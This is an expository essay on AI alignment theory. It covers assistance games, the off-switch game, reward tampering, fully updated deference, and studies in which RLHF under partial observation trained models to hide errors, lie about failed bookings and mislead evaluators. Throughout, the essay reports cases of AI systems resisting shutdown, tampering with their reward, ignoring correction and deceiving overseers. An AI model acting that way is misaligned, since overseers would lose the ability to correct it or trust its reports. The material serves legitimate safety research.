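Letting the assistant see correct reward values would also defeat most of the model's purpose. The assistant would learn her type from a single trip, which would remove her reason to teach it and soon its reason to ask her questions.

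Uncertainty about the reward matters only if the AI can reduce it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in their paper on the off-switch game that an agent unable to learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were the true reward. If the assistant could not learn, it would treat every two-stop flight as worth +10 and book it every time. It has a reason to hold back only because it can learn from her rebookings, her answers or her use of an off switch.

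In some models, the assistant does see the reward. The one that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study sees it after each round, and their learning algorithms use it to learn how to respond to the human's actions. The assistant still can't tell what reward a different action would have produced, because that depends on θ. The human's preference may also change between rounds. If the traveller minds stops on work trips but not on holidays, a reward of −40 after a work trip comes too late to help with that trip and could mislead the assistant about the next one. She has new private information in every round, so the assistant must keep paying attention to what she does.

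In that model, the revealed number is by assumption the true reward value. A real system gets its number through an app, a sensor or a file, and may be able to change the number it receives.

### When the number becomes the goal

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that receives a large reward when something about the world satisfies people, and has to work out what that something was. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them. The paper argues that no observation can refute this conclusion, and that it gives the agent an incentive to take control of its reward.

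The rule from the flight example applies here too. Suppose the traveller rates each trip from 0 to 10 in an app, and the assistant aims for whatever earns high ratings. Its experience could mean that good trips matter, or that the number stored in the app matters. Every ordinary trip fits both explanations equally well, so these trips never change the odds between them. If the assistant stored a 10 itself, it would receive a 10, as the second explanation predicts.

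An assistant that thought the second explanation unlikely might still test it. Suppose it gives that explanation a probability of 10 per cent, and honest work earns an average rating of 6. Storing its own 10 earns a reward of 10 if the reward depends on the stored number and 0 if it depends on the trip. The expected reward is therefore 1, which is 5 less than for honest work. But if the reward does depend on the number, the assistant can gain an extra 4 on every later trip. That possibility adds an expected 0.4 per trip, so the test has a positive expected value if at least 13 trips follow, provided that it settles the question and nobody intervenes.

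People would try to intervene, and an agent whose goal is to keep receiving tens has a reason to stop them. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. Such an agent has a substitute objective, like the coding agent that works for a high launch-day rating.

One reply is to treat the rating as evidence about the objective rather than as the objective itself. If the assistant's goal is the value of the trip to the traveller, it gains nothing by storing its own 10, because it would store the same 10 whatever her type and so learn nothing from reading it back. Assistance games work this way, and the reply succeeds within the model. But someone still has to build a system with that goal, and the usual training methods supply numbers rather than a goal. Cohen and colleagues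 list five approaches to the problem and have concerns about all of them: inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave; myopia; imitation; risk aversion; and quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a remedy for one form of tampering, called "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. The agent predicts what each plan would lead to and scores the result with its current reward function. Installing a more generous function therefore wouldn't raise a plan's score. The agent might still feed false information to its current function, such as a forged report of a pleasant trip, and preventing that takes a separate safeguard.

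Another doubt is whether trained systems pursue reward at all. Training uses reward to strengthen some kinds of behaviour and weaken others, which may produce a system that cares about good trips or low fares and never considers the reward itself. Cohen discussed this question in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. If trained systems don't necessarily pursue reward, the argument applies only to agents that plan to obtain future rewards and treat the meaning of those rewards as an open question. How many future systems will fit that description is an empirical question.

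### Less to learn, less reason to ask

An assistant with the right objective has a different problem. It defers because the traveller knows θ and it doesn't, but every rebooking teaches it more about θ, which weakens its reason to defer.

Suppose the assistant booked the first flight without asking and is now considering the same kind of flight for her second trip. If it asks, she will approve only if she doesn't mind stops. If p is the probability that she minds, booking is worth 60 − 100p, asking is worth 60(1 − p), and doing neither is worth 0. Before the first trip, booking was worth 10 and asking 30, so asking had an advantage of 20. If she rebooked the first trip, the best alternative to asking is now to drop the flight, and asking has an advantage of only 6.7. If she kept the first booking, the best alternative is to book without asking, and the advantage is 7.3. The assistant has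 less reason to ask in both cases, and it wouldn't ask in either if interrupting her lowered the shared reward by 10.

Conflicting evidence can again give the AI a reason to ask. If she kept the first booking and changed the second, the probability that she minds would rise to 0.64, and the advantage of asking about a third flight would be 21.6.

Neth shows that a small error can be enough to make a confident AI act alone. In an example from Stuart Russell, a co-creator of the off-switch game, an assistant called Rob can either book an expensive hotel for Alice or defer to her. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking is then worth 10 on average and deferring 18, an advantage of 8 for deferring. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5, an advantage of 0.5.

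Alice's answer might mislead Rob because he mishears her or because she isn't honest with herself. Suppose this happens with probability ε (epsilon). In the second case deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2 per cent. In the first case he would keep deferring until about 31 per cent of her answers were misleading. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds a similar trade-off between the agent's uncertainty and the human's errors in games where the agent also faces an adversary.

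At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but he would book the hotel whatever she said. Hearing her answer can't lower the expected reward of an agent like Rob as long as he can ignore it, but deferring means doing as she says. Neth grants that ignoring her may be reasonable if Rob's prior is sound, but objects that the off-switch game was supposed to make people safe without anyone having to get that prior right.

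### Fully updated deference

The research institute MIRI calls a more general version of this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. When people try to switch it off, the AI has some reason to let them take over, because they know the colour. But it can do better by asking them which colour they like and then making the paperclips.

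Suppose an AI has two equally likely theories of what people want. Its best plan for either theory is worth 100 if that theory is right and 0 if it's wrong. If the AI is shut down, people will achieve 60 on their own. Guessing is worth 50 on average, so the AI would accept shutdown rather than guess. But if it can stay on and find out which theory is right before acting, it expects 100. An AI that foresees this has a reason to protect itself from shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

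Preventing the AI from learning doesn't help, because the AI defers only if it regards the overseer's decisions as evidence of what she values, and it can learn from that evidence. If her decisions weren't evidence, her use of the switch would be no more informative than the lightning in the original game, and the AI would have no reason to allow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty when they noted that the switch is the only source of information in their model, and that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

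But uncertainty alone does not cause conflict. In the example with two theories, a rational overseer who agreed with the AI's figures would leave it running, because she would also prefer 100 to 60. She would switch it off only if she made a mistake or if the truth was something neither theory includes. An AI that assigns zero probability to every theory outside its list can never conclude that one of them is true, so it will attribute her decision to a mistake.

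Russell and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how serious this is in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell replied that an AI would become certain of something very bad only if its designers had given the right answer a probability of zero. With a broad prior, the AI would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Observing is also an action, so the AI would have a reason to ask first if observing might do harm, and there is nothing to object to if observing is certain to be harmless. He added that a small error needn't matter much. If the AI's version of human values gave people 99.9 per cent of what the correct version would, they would probably still be far better off than without its help.

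Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring once more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before the AI is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently state to leave the AI far from human values, even after it has seen all the useful evidence. Nobody would need to switch off an AI with a perfect rule, but an AI with an imperfect one wouldn't let anyone correct the rule.

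According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question is whether the AI could end up with a model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9 per cent describes the result, not the error in the model, so he is assuming that a small error has a small effect. Yudkowsky's claim covers every rule anyone can now state, but he doesn't prove it in the exchange.

A small version of the problem can occur in the flight example. Suppose the traveller objects to flights that leave before dawn, but the assistant's model allows only for a dislike of stops. She changes two early flights that also have stops, and the assistant becomes 98 per cent sure that she objects to stops. It then books a direct flight at five in the morning without asking. She changes that too, but in the assistant's model neither type of traveller has a reason to change a direct flight, so it treats the change as random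 and stays 98 per cent sure of the wrong explanation.

### A sign error in the reward

Carey's examples in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* show the effect of a single programming mistake. The human's θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Action a is worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and action a′ is always worth 1. She knows θ and recommends an action. The AI has the right formula in 90 per cent of cases, but in the other 10 per cent a sign error changes it to 2 + 52θ, so a appears to be worth 2 or 54.

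The faulty AI prefers option a for either value of θ, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, θ is 1 and the formula is wrong, and the overseer loses 50. These losses lower her average payoff by 2.5. No case is worth more than 2, so she would do better without the AI, whatever she recommends.

Carey then adds a shutdown instruction, which the faulty AI ignores because it expects to gain 54 by carrying on. He tries several repairs:

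| Repair | What the faulty AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction | Shuts down when told to | She can secure an average of 0.9 |
| The same, but the AI can avoid the state where the instruction works | Avoids it | The average is negative again |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does an AI with the right formula | The average is 0 |
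| Pay as much for shutdown as the AI expects from continuing | Depends on whether avoiding the instruction brings a tiny gain or a tiny loss | Works only if there is a loss |

Carey chose the figures, and the negative average depends on them. If the human always recommends the better action and there is no shutdown option, the average is about −1.05. It would be positive if fewer than about 6 per cent of systems had the fault. But a faulty system would still ignore the human, however rare the fault was, so a positive average would not mean that the switch worked.

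The theorem behind the off-switch game does not cover this AI, because the theorem assumes correct beliefs about the reward. If the AI has the sign of the reward wrong, its objective differs from the overseer's, even though its designers meant the two to be the same. Seeing the correct reward of −50 would reveal the mistake, but only after the loss had occurred.

Carey also examines a proposed test for such faults. The AI obeys for a trial period, checks whether its model predicts the human's choices, and defers to the human permanently if the predictions fail. A fault in the AI's categories can defeat the test. Suppose the human always picks the better of two actions, but the AI records both as the same action and always performs the worse one. Its predictions look perfect throughout the trial, so it keeps performing the worse action afterward. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential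 Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that researchers should try other ways to make systems correctable besides uncertainty about the reward.

### Reasons to accept correction once θ is known

The 2025 paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* begins with an agent that maximises a single stream of reward. The agent can shut down, which earns 0 for ever, or rewire itself so that every later reward is more than twice the highest it could ordinarily get. Soares and colleagues proposed five requirements for corrigibility in 2015. The paper proves that no single reward function can meet all five in every environment that contains these two options and a catastrophic action, so it uses a ranked objective instead.

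*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve a human's preferences, and describes getting an AI to do that as a difficult open problem. Its method can modify any goal so that the AI accepts updates to that goal. According to the paper, the method meets four of the requirements and an extension addresses the fifth.

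Benavoli and colleagues question whether there is a single θ for the AI to learn. They consider it unrealistic to describe a person's preferences with one precise utility function, since she may be unable to compare some options. In that case, no amount of observation would give the AI a complete ranking. This might preserve a reason for the AI to ask her, but only if it leaves those comparisons unresolved instead of averaging over the possibilities and acting on the average.

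The overseer may also be useful for catching the AI's mistakes, as well as for revealing her preferences. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent gains from weakening human control if it regards its goal as settled, meaning that it is sure of both the goal and its own competence. This holds for almost any goal, because people might use their control to stop the agent. It holds even if the agent wants people to be well off. If ten people hold the veto and the AI cares equally about ten million, manipulating the ten harms only one-millionth of the population. But an agent that knows what people want, and suspects that it may go about it badly, still has a reason to keep an overseer who can correct it. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common settled agents are, and that nobody has tested whether AI systems regard their own competence as settled.

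The overseer's knowledge of the world can also give the assistant a reason to ask. Suppose the assistant has become certain that the traveller doesn't mind stops, so the flight is worth +60 if she needs it. There is a 20 per cent chance that her meeting has moved, which only she would know, and the flight would then be worth −100. Booking without asking is worth 28 on average and asking is worth 48. The advantage of asking is 20, the same as before the first trip, when the assistant knew nothing about her type. If the assistant can read her calendar, it no longer has this reason to ask either.

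## What happens when the AI is trained on the judgments of an overseer who sees only part?

In an assistance game, the AI is assumed to pursue the overseer's reward. Developers can't give a real system that objective directly, so they usually train it on people's judgments of what it did. If those people see only part of what happened, the AI can end up with a different objective from theirs, even if every judgment was honest and the developers meant the two objectives to match.

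### From judgments to an objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with comparisons. The overseer looks at two runs of the AI, such as two answers or two attempts at a task, and picks the better one. The designer then fits a reward model, a program that scores runs so that the scores predict her choices, and trains the AI to produce runs that score highly. The usual assumption is that she sometimes picks the worse run, but does so less often when the difference is large:

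P(she prefers run 1 to run 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂))).

G is the return, the total reward of a run, and β (beta) measures how consistently the overseer chooses. If β is 1 and she picks run 1 about 73 per cent of the time, its return must be 1 higher than the other run's. With enough comparisons, the designer can work out every return except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

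This calculation assumes that the overseer sees everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the AI sees the full state of the world, while the overseer sees only an observation of each run, such as a log. She forms a belief about what happened and compares runs by the return she expects each had, given that belief. Standard training treats her choices as if they were based on the runs themselves, so it gives each run the return she expects it had, G_obs, instead of its true return, G.

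J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over the runs that a policy produces. Lang and colleagues show that if the same events always produce the same log, training on unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

The overseer still wants a high J, but the AI now pursues J_obs instead, so the two no longer share a reward. Her feedback may reflect her values perfectly, but it is about what she thought had happened, and training mistakenly treats it as feedback on what actually happened.

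### Overestimation and underestimation

Suppose a task is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest policy succeeds 50 per cent of the time and logs every result, so J and J_obs are both 0.50. Another policy succeeds 45 per cent of the time and suppresses all messages, so the overseer always sees the same clean log. Since many programs print something only when they fail, she takes the clean log to mean an 80 per cent chance of success. The second policy's J is 0.45 and its J_obs is 0.80, so training selects it, although she would be better off with the honest one.

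Lang and colleagues split her errors into two parts. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which she overrates it, and the underestimation error is the amount by which she underrates it:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

When the second policy fails, she overrates the run by 0.80, and this happens 55 per cent of the time, for an average overestimation of 0.44. When it succeeds, she underrates the run by 0.20, and this happens 45 per cent of the time, for an average underestimation of 0.09. The difference is 0.35, which is exactly the gap between J_obs and J. The same holds for every policy:

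J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻.

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. The policy that suppresses messages meets both conditions relative to the honest one, with overestimation rising from 0 to 0.44 and J_obs from 0.50 to 0.80. Lang and colleagues follow a definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which doesn't require the AI to intend to deceive anyone. Some other researchers do require intention.

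Overjustification is the opposite fault. A policy overjustifies relative to a reference policy if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower. The overseer gets a more accurate picture, but with a loss she wouldn't have chosen. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. Using the whole hour for the report leaves the adviser better informed about the past week but is a worse use of the meeting.

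Their main theorem is that a policy optimal for J_obs but not for J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy optimal for J but not for J_obs. The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so J_obs minus J is larger for the first. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the first policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation combined with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with a lower J is overjustification.

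The theorem also covers direct preference optimization, a variant that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The theorem gives no estimate of how much the overseer loses. In the example she loses only 0.05, and she would have lost nothing if she had taken the clean log to mean a 48 per cent chance of success. That estimate would still have been slightly too high, but the honest policy would have had the higher J_obs.

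### Trust and suspicion can both go wrong

Lang and colleagues test whether it is enough for the overseer to be more suspicious of clean logs. In their example, an agent first installs a graphics driver, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also redirect error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The overseer dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5.

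If the installation succeeds half the time, trying openly has an average return of 3.5, and trying with errors hidden has an average return of 3. When a log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there (a return of 1) or hidden a failure (a return of −5). If the overseer considers these equally likely, she rates the log at −2, while she rates an open failure at −4. Hiding errors therefore has a J_obs of 4.5, compared with 3.5 for trying openly, so training selects it. Training would select the open attempt only if she were more than 83 per cent sure that such a log hides a failure.

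Now suppose the installation succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. The best policy is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1, since trying openly is worth −2.5. But stopping produces a silent log, and a suspicious overseer who thinks such a log hides a failure 90 per cent of the time rates it at −4.4. Training therefore selects the open attempt, which will probably fail but shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true average return by 3.5.

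In this case, training would not lead the AI to stop, however suspicious the overseer was. When the AI tries with errors hidden and fails, the overseer sees the same silent log as when it stops. But trying occasionally produces a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping.

In another example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can next install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success and failure are equally likely, and compared with stopping, success is worth 5 and failure −1. Normal logging reports only failures, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but reduces the value of success to 4 because the overseer doesn't want to read the extra output.

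Attempting the installation with normal logging is best, with an average of 2. But if the overseer thinks a silent log means success 90 per cent of the time, she rates it at 4.5, and training selects stopping because the agent gets credit for an installation it never attempted. If she puts the chance of success at 10 per cent, training selects detailed logging. The switch between the two comes at 30 per cent. Training never selects normal logging, because stopping always leaves a silent log and avoids the risk of a visible failure.

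### What the overseer can correct by herself

Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the overseer knows exactly which policy produced a log and reasons perfectly about it. In the example with the clean log, she would know that the policy succeeds 45 per cent of the time and would interpret the log as a 45 per cent chance of success. She would still overrate every failure and underrate every success, but the errors would cancel out on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. A policy also changes during training, so she would have to keep revising her interpretation of the same log.

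If the executive must give a log the same rating whichever policy produced it, there may be no rating that leads training to select the best policy. Lang and colleagues show this with a small example that fits the login case. The agent can leave the login module alone, apply a patch that hides the fault, or make a proper repair. A successful repair leaves the same log as the patch, but the repair occasionally fails to install, which leaves the same log as doing nothing. Suppose the repair is clearly the best choice. If she rates the log showing a repair above the unchanged one, training selects the patch, which produces that log every time. If she rates it lower, training selects doing nothing. No rating, honest or strategic, makes the repair the clear winner, so whoever designs the training or the log has to fix the problem.

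### What the designer can recover

If the designer knows what the overseer saw and what she believed after each log, the designer can attribute her rating to what she thought had happened. In the NumPy example, an overseer who is 90 per cent confident of success rates a silent log at 4.5 more than stopping is worth. A designer who knows the value of stopping can then infer that success is worth 4.5/0.9, or 5.

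The designer can use other runs to work out the value of stopping. The overseer can tell a run that does nothing from a run that immediately tries NumPy and fails, and the difference between her ratings of the two is the loss from a failure. The designer can add that loss back to her rating of a run that installs Python and then visibly fails, which gives the value of installing Python and stopping. The overseer's feedback therefore determines all the returns, apart from the usual constant.

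This doesn't work for CUDA. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. Suppose the overseer considers the two cases equally likely when she sees a success. If success is worth 10 in both cases, she rates it at 10. She would give the same rating if success were worth 0 with errors visible and 20 with errors hidden. A designer can't tell which values are correct from any number of comparisons, and choosing the wrong ones would train the agent to hide its errors.

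Lang and colleagues call what remains the ambiguity. Adding some function G′ to the true returns leaves all her choices unchanged if G′ averages to zero under her belief after every possible observation. G′ must also come from some assignment of rewards to states, since returns are sums of such rewards. The functions that meet both conditions form the ambiguity, and every return function compatible with her feedback has the form

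G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant. If the ambiguity contains only zero, knowing her beliefs is enough. Otherwise, the designer needs information from outside the feedback. Lang and colleagues even give an example in which a compatible return function leads to a worse policy than ordinary training would have produced.

The researchers tested the remedy by simulating an overseer who follows their model exactly. They trained a reward model on her choices, either in the standard way or by accounting for her beliefs, and then computed the best policy for the learned reward.

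| Task, chance of success | Overseer's reading of a silent log | Best policy | Standard training | Training that models her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Try openly | Try, hide errors | Try, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Try openly | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Try, normal logging | Stop | Try, normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Try, normal logging | Try, detailed logging | Try, normal logging |

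Modelling the overseer's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. The theory predicts the failure in the first row because of the ambiguity about successful installations. The same ambiguity exists in the second row, where Lang and colleagues attribute the good result to luck.

In practice, a designer would know the overseer's beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. However, the multiplier can be large. In the NumPy example, if the overseer's confidence in a silent log is 0.9 and the designer assumes 0.8, the inferred value of success is about 5.6 instead of 5. If her confidence is 0.1 and the designer assumes 0.2, the inferred value is 2.5, and training would wrongly select detailed logging.

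### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people think in terms of features, such as whether the code works or whether a robot has grasped a ball, rather than forming a probability for every possible sequence of events in a computer system. They describe a 2017 experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand by watching video. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, but people rewarded it because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. A designer who knew what these people believed could attribute the reward to grasping instead of hovering.

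In this model, the return of a run is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the overseer values it. Her rating is the same sum, calculated from the features she believes are present. The model also covers an overseer who sees everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof that is too hard for her.

Suppose the overseer values working code at 6 and readable code at 2. After reading one report, she believes the code is both, and she rates it 8. After reading another, she believes the code is readable but has only a 50% chance of working, and she rates it 5. A designer who knows these beliefs can infer from the two ratings that she values working code at 6 and readable code at 2. If the code in the first report turns out not to work, the designer can score that run at 2, which is twice the second rating minus the first (2 × 5 − 8).

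But suppose she judges whether code works by how readable it is, so she is always as confident that a program works as she is that it is readable. From her ratings, the AI can then learn only that the two features together are worth 8. A readable program that doesn't work could be worth 2, 8 or nothing, and her ratings would be the same.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no ambiguity remains. It is enough that the true features of every possible run equal a weighted sum of the feature combinations the designer believes in after various observations, as in the first example. She can therefore be wrong about many runs and still reveal what she values, if her beliefs vary in enough different ways.

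The designer also doesn't need an exact model of the overseer's beliefs. A broader model will do if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. Lang and Forré propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, hoping that a linear map can translate these into human concepts. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal. The correction also requires someone or something to determine which features a run really had, which the overseer often couldn't do.

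### Experiments with limited evaluators

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a situation very like the one in the theory. A chatbot tries to book something for a user, such as a flight, but its booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot with a thumbs up or thumbs down, tending to give a thumbs down when it mentioned the error.

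The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, and repeatedly trained it on this feedback. The model learned responses that hid the failed booking: saying that it had succeeded, talking users out of booking (for instance, by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather), or carrying on as if it had never tried.

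Real people can be misled in a similar way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments. The study used 250 questions from each task, and the judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

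The researchers used three training rewards. For the passages, one reward model imitated people who had judged similar answers without a time limit, and another learned from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with the students' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between the students' own judgments.

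| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people approved | Judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, ChatbotArena reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. Compared with the untrained model, J_obs rose while J hardly changed, and overestimation grew, which is the pattern Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. In the first row, people did worse than chance after training.

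The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed them all. The students were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

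Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training in general. The judges could see the whole passage or program, so they lacked time rather than access. People with more time or expertise might do better, and the study covered only two kinds of task.

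### Why the change can escape notice

A designer who asks people whether the trained model has improved may get the wrong answer, since the model has learned to convince those same people. In tests by Wen and colleagues, a tool that reads a model's internal activity didn't help either. It detected faulty code almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write it, but it did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead people as an unintended result of training.

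Detection is even harder if the AI knows something about who is judging it. In another situation that Williams and colleagues created, simulated users told a chatbot about harmful urges, such as wanting to take drugs again. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging those urges, it learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

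These users could see everything the chatbot wrote, but their feedback was still a poor guide because they rewarded what they wanted to hear. The result is still relevant to overseers who see only part, because an AI that can tell overseers apart can learn what each one fails to notice. Williams and colleagues point out that this is less of a risk with paid evaluators, because the AI usually knows nothing about the person who will judge a particular answer.

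The researchers tried two remedies, and both worked poorly. They first mixed in examples of safe behaviour. Even when these made up three-quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful advice, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a way of hiding an error.

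Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. Their results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how common such feedback is. They found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial systems.

Lang and colleagues cite some evidence from a larger system, OpenAI's o1. The system card, a safety report that OpenAI published with the model in 2024, describes cases in which o1 knowingly gave users false information or left out something important. Training on the judgments of people who missed such behaviour could have caused it, but a report of the behaviour alone can't rule out other causes.

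## Would a helpful AI ever limit what its overseer sees?

An AI trained on the ratings of an overseer who sees only part of what happens may learn to hide its failures from her. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an AI that fully shares her reward would sometimes hide things from her, for her benefit.

### What counts as interference

An action interferes with the overseer's observations if the AI could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave her more information. This definition separates hiding from ordinary trade-offs. For example, an AI that skips a progress report to finish an urgent repair sooner isn't interfering, because sending the report would have delayed the repair and so had a different effect on the world.

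As in the off-switch games, one observation is more informative than another if the second is a blurred copy of the first. The overseer could make the copy by deleting parts or adding noise, without knowing the state of the world, but couldn't recover the original from it. For example, a full log is more informative than the same log without its error messages. The statistician David Blackwell published this idea in the early 1950s. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), the more informative signal is more useful for every decision. Many pairs can't be ranked, such as tomorrow's temperature and tomorrow's rainfall, because you can't work out either one from the other.

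The definition doesn't account for what the overseer already knows. If she has seen which version of Linux her machine runs and the version can't change, an AI that hides it from her an hour later still counts as interfering. Emmons and colleagues consider this a minor flaw that doesn't affect their results.

In the opening example, the AI does better by letting the overseer see more. It is about to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The overseer can see whether it worked only if the AI turns logging on first. Either way, she then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, and not running it is worth 0.

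With logging off, the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and the payoff is 0. With logging on, she runs it only after a success, and the average payoff is 0.5. The AI shares that payoff, so it turns logging on, even though this exposes its failures. An agent that maximises her ratings can instead have an incentive to hide its failures, which Lang and colleagues describe as deceptive inflation.

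Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the AI has no private information, meaning the overseer can work out everything it has observed from her own observations, then in at least one team optimum the AI doesn't interfere with what she sees. Because she knows what the AI has seen, it can show her everything, and she can work out what it would have hidden and act as she would have if it had.

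### A list with the incompatible versions removed

This argument fails if the AI has private information, because the overseer can't imitate a choice that depends on something she hasn't seen. In the researchers' example, the overseer wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA and asks her computer which are available. Some of the available versions don't work with her other software. The AI knows which versions are compatible but not which are available, and the overseer will see only which are available. Installing a version that is both available and compatible gives a reward of 1, and anything else gives 0. At least one version is always both.

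The AI can't send her a message and can only remove versions from the list before she sees it. This gives it 2^10, or 1,024, options, and all of them except removing nothing interfere with her observations.

Suppose every combination with at least one working version is equally likely. If the AI leaves the list alone, she has to guess among the available versions and picks a working one about 53 per cent of the time. If the AI removes every incompatible version, anything left will work, and the payoff is always 1. An AI that always shows the full list can't achieve this, because the list is then the same whatever the AI knows about compatibility. Every team optimum in this game therefore involves interference.

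The overseer doesn't have to understand the arrangement to benefit from it. The warehouse operator had to work out what the robot's question implied, but here the overseer can install anything on the list without interpreting it.

### One action or a whole policy

Considered on its own, removing a version from the list hides information. The overseer can't reconstruct the full list from the shorter one, and if she doesn't know why the version is missing, she learns nothing from its absence.

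But if she knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell that every version on the list is compatible, which the full list wouldn't have told her. She still can't tell whether a missing version is unavailable or incompatible. Neither list can be produced from the other, so the filtered list is no longer less informative. Emmons and colleagues describe this as interference at the level of the action but not the policy.

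"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" proves that every assistance game has a team optimum in which the AI's policy, taken as a whole, doesn't interfere with what the overseer can learn. This extends to two parties the theorem that free information never hurts a single decision-maker. Single actions under such a policy can still look like interference. In one of the paper's examples, the overseer's display shows a random number below zero when it is cold outside and a random number above zero when it is warm. An AI with better evidence could overwrite the display with its own estimate of the temperature. This destroys the original reading, but an overseer who knows the policy learns more about the weather than the original reading would have told her. Doing nothing can also count as interference. If the AI knows that a door is locked and doesn't try the handle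 in front of her, it withholds a failed attempt that would have shown her the door is locked.

All this depends on what the overseer knows about the AI. For example, one version of CUDA is equally likely to be available or not and, independently, equally likely to be compatible or not. It is missing from the filtered list.

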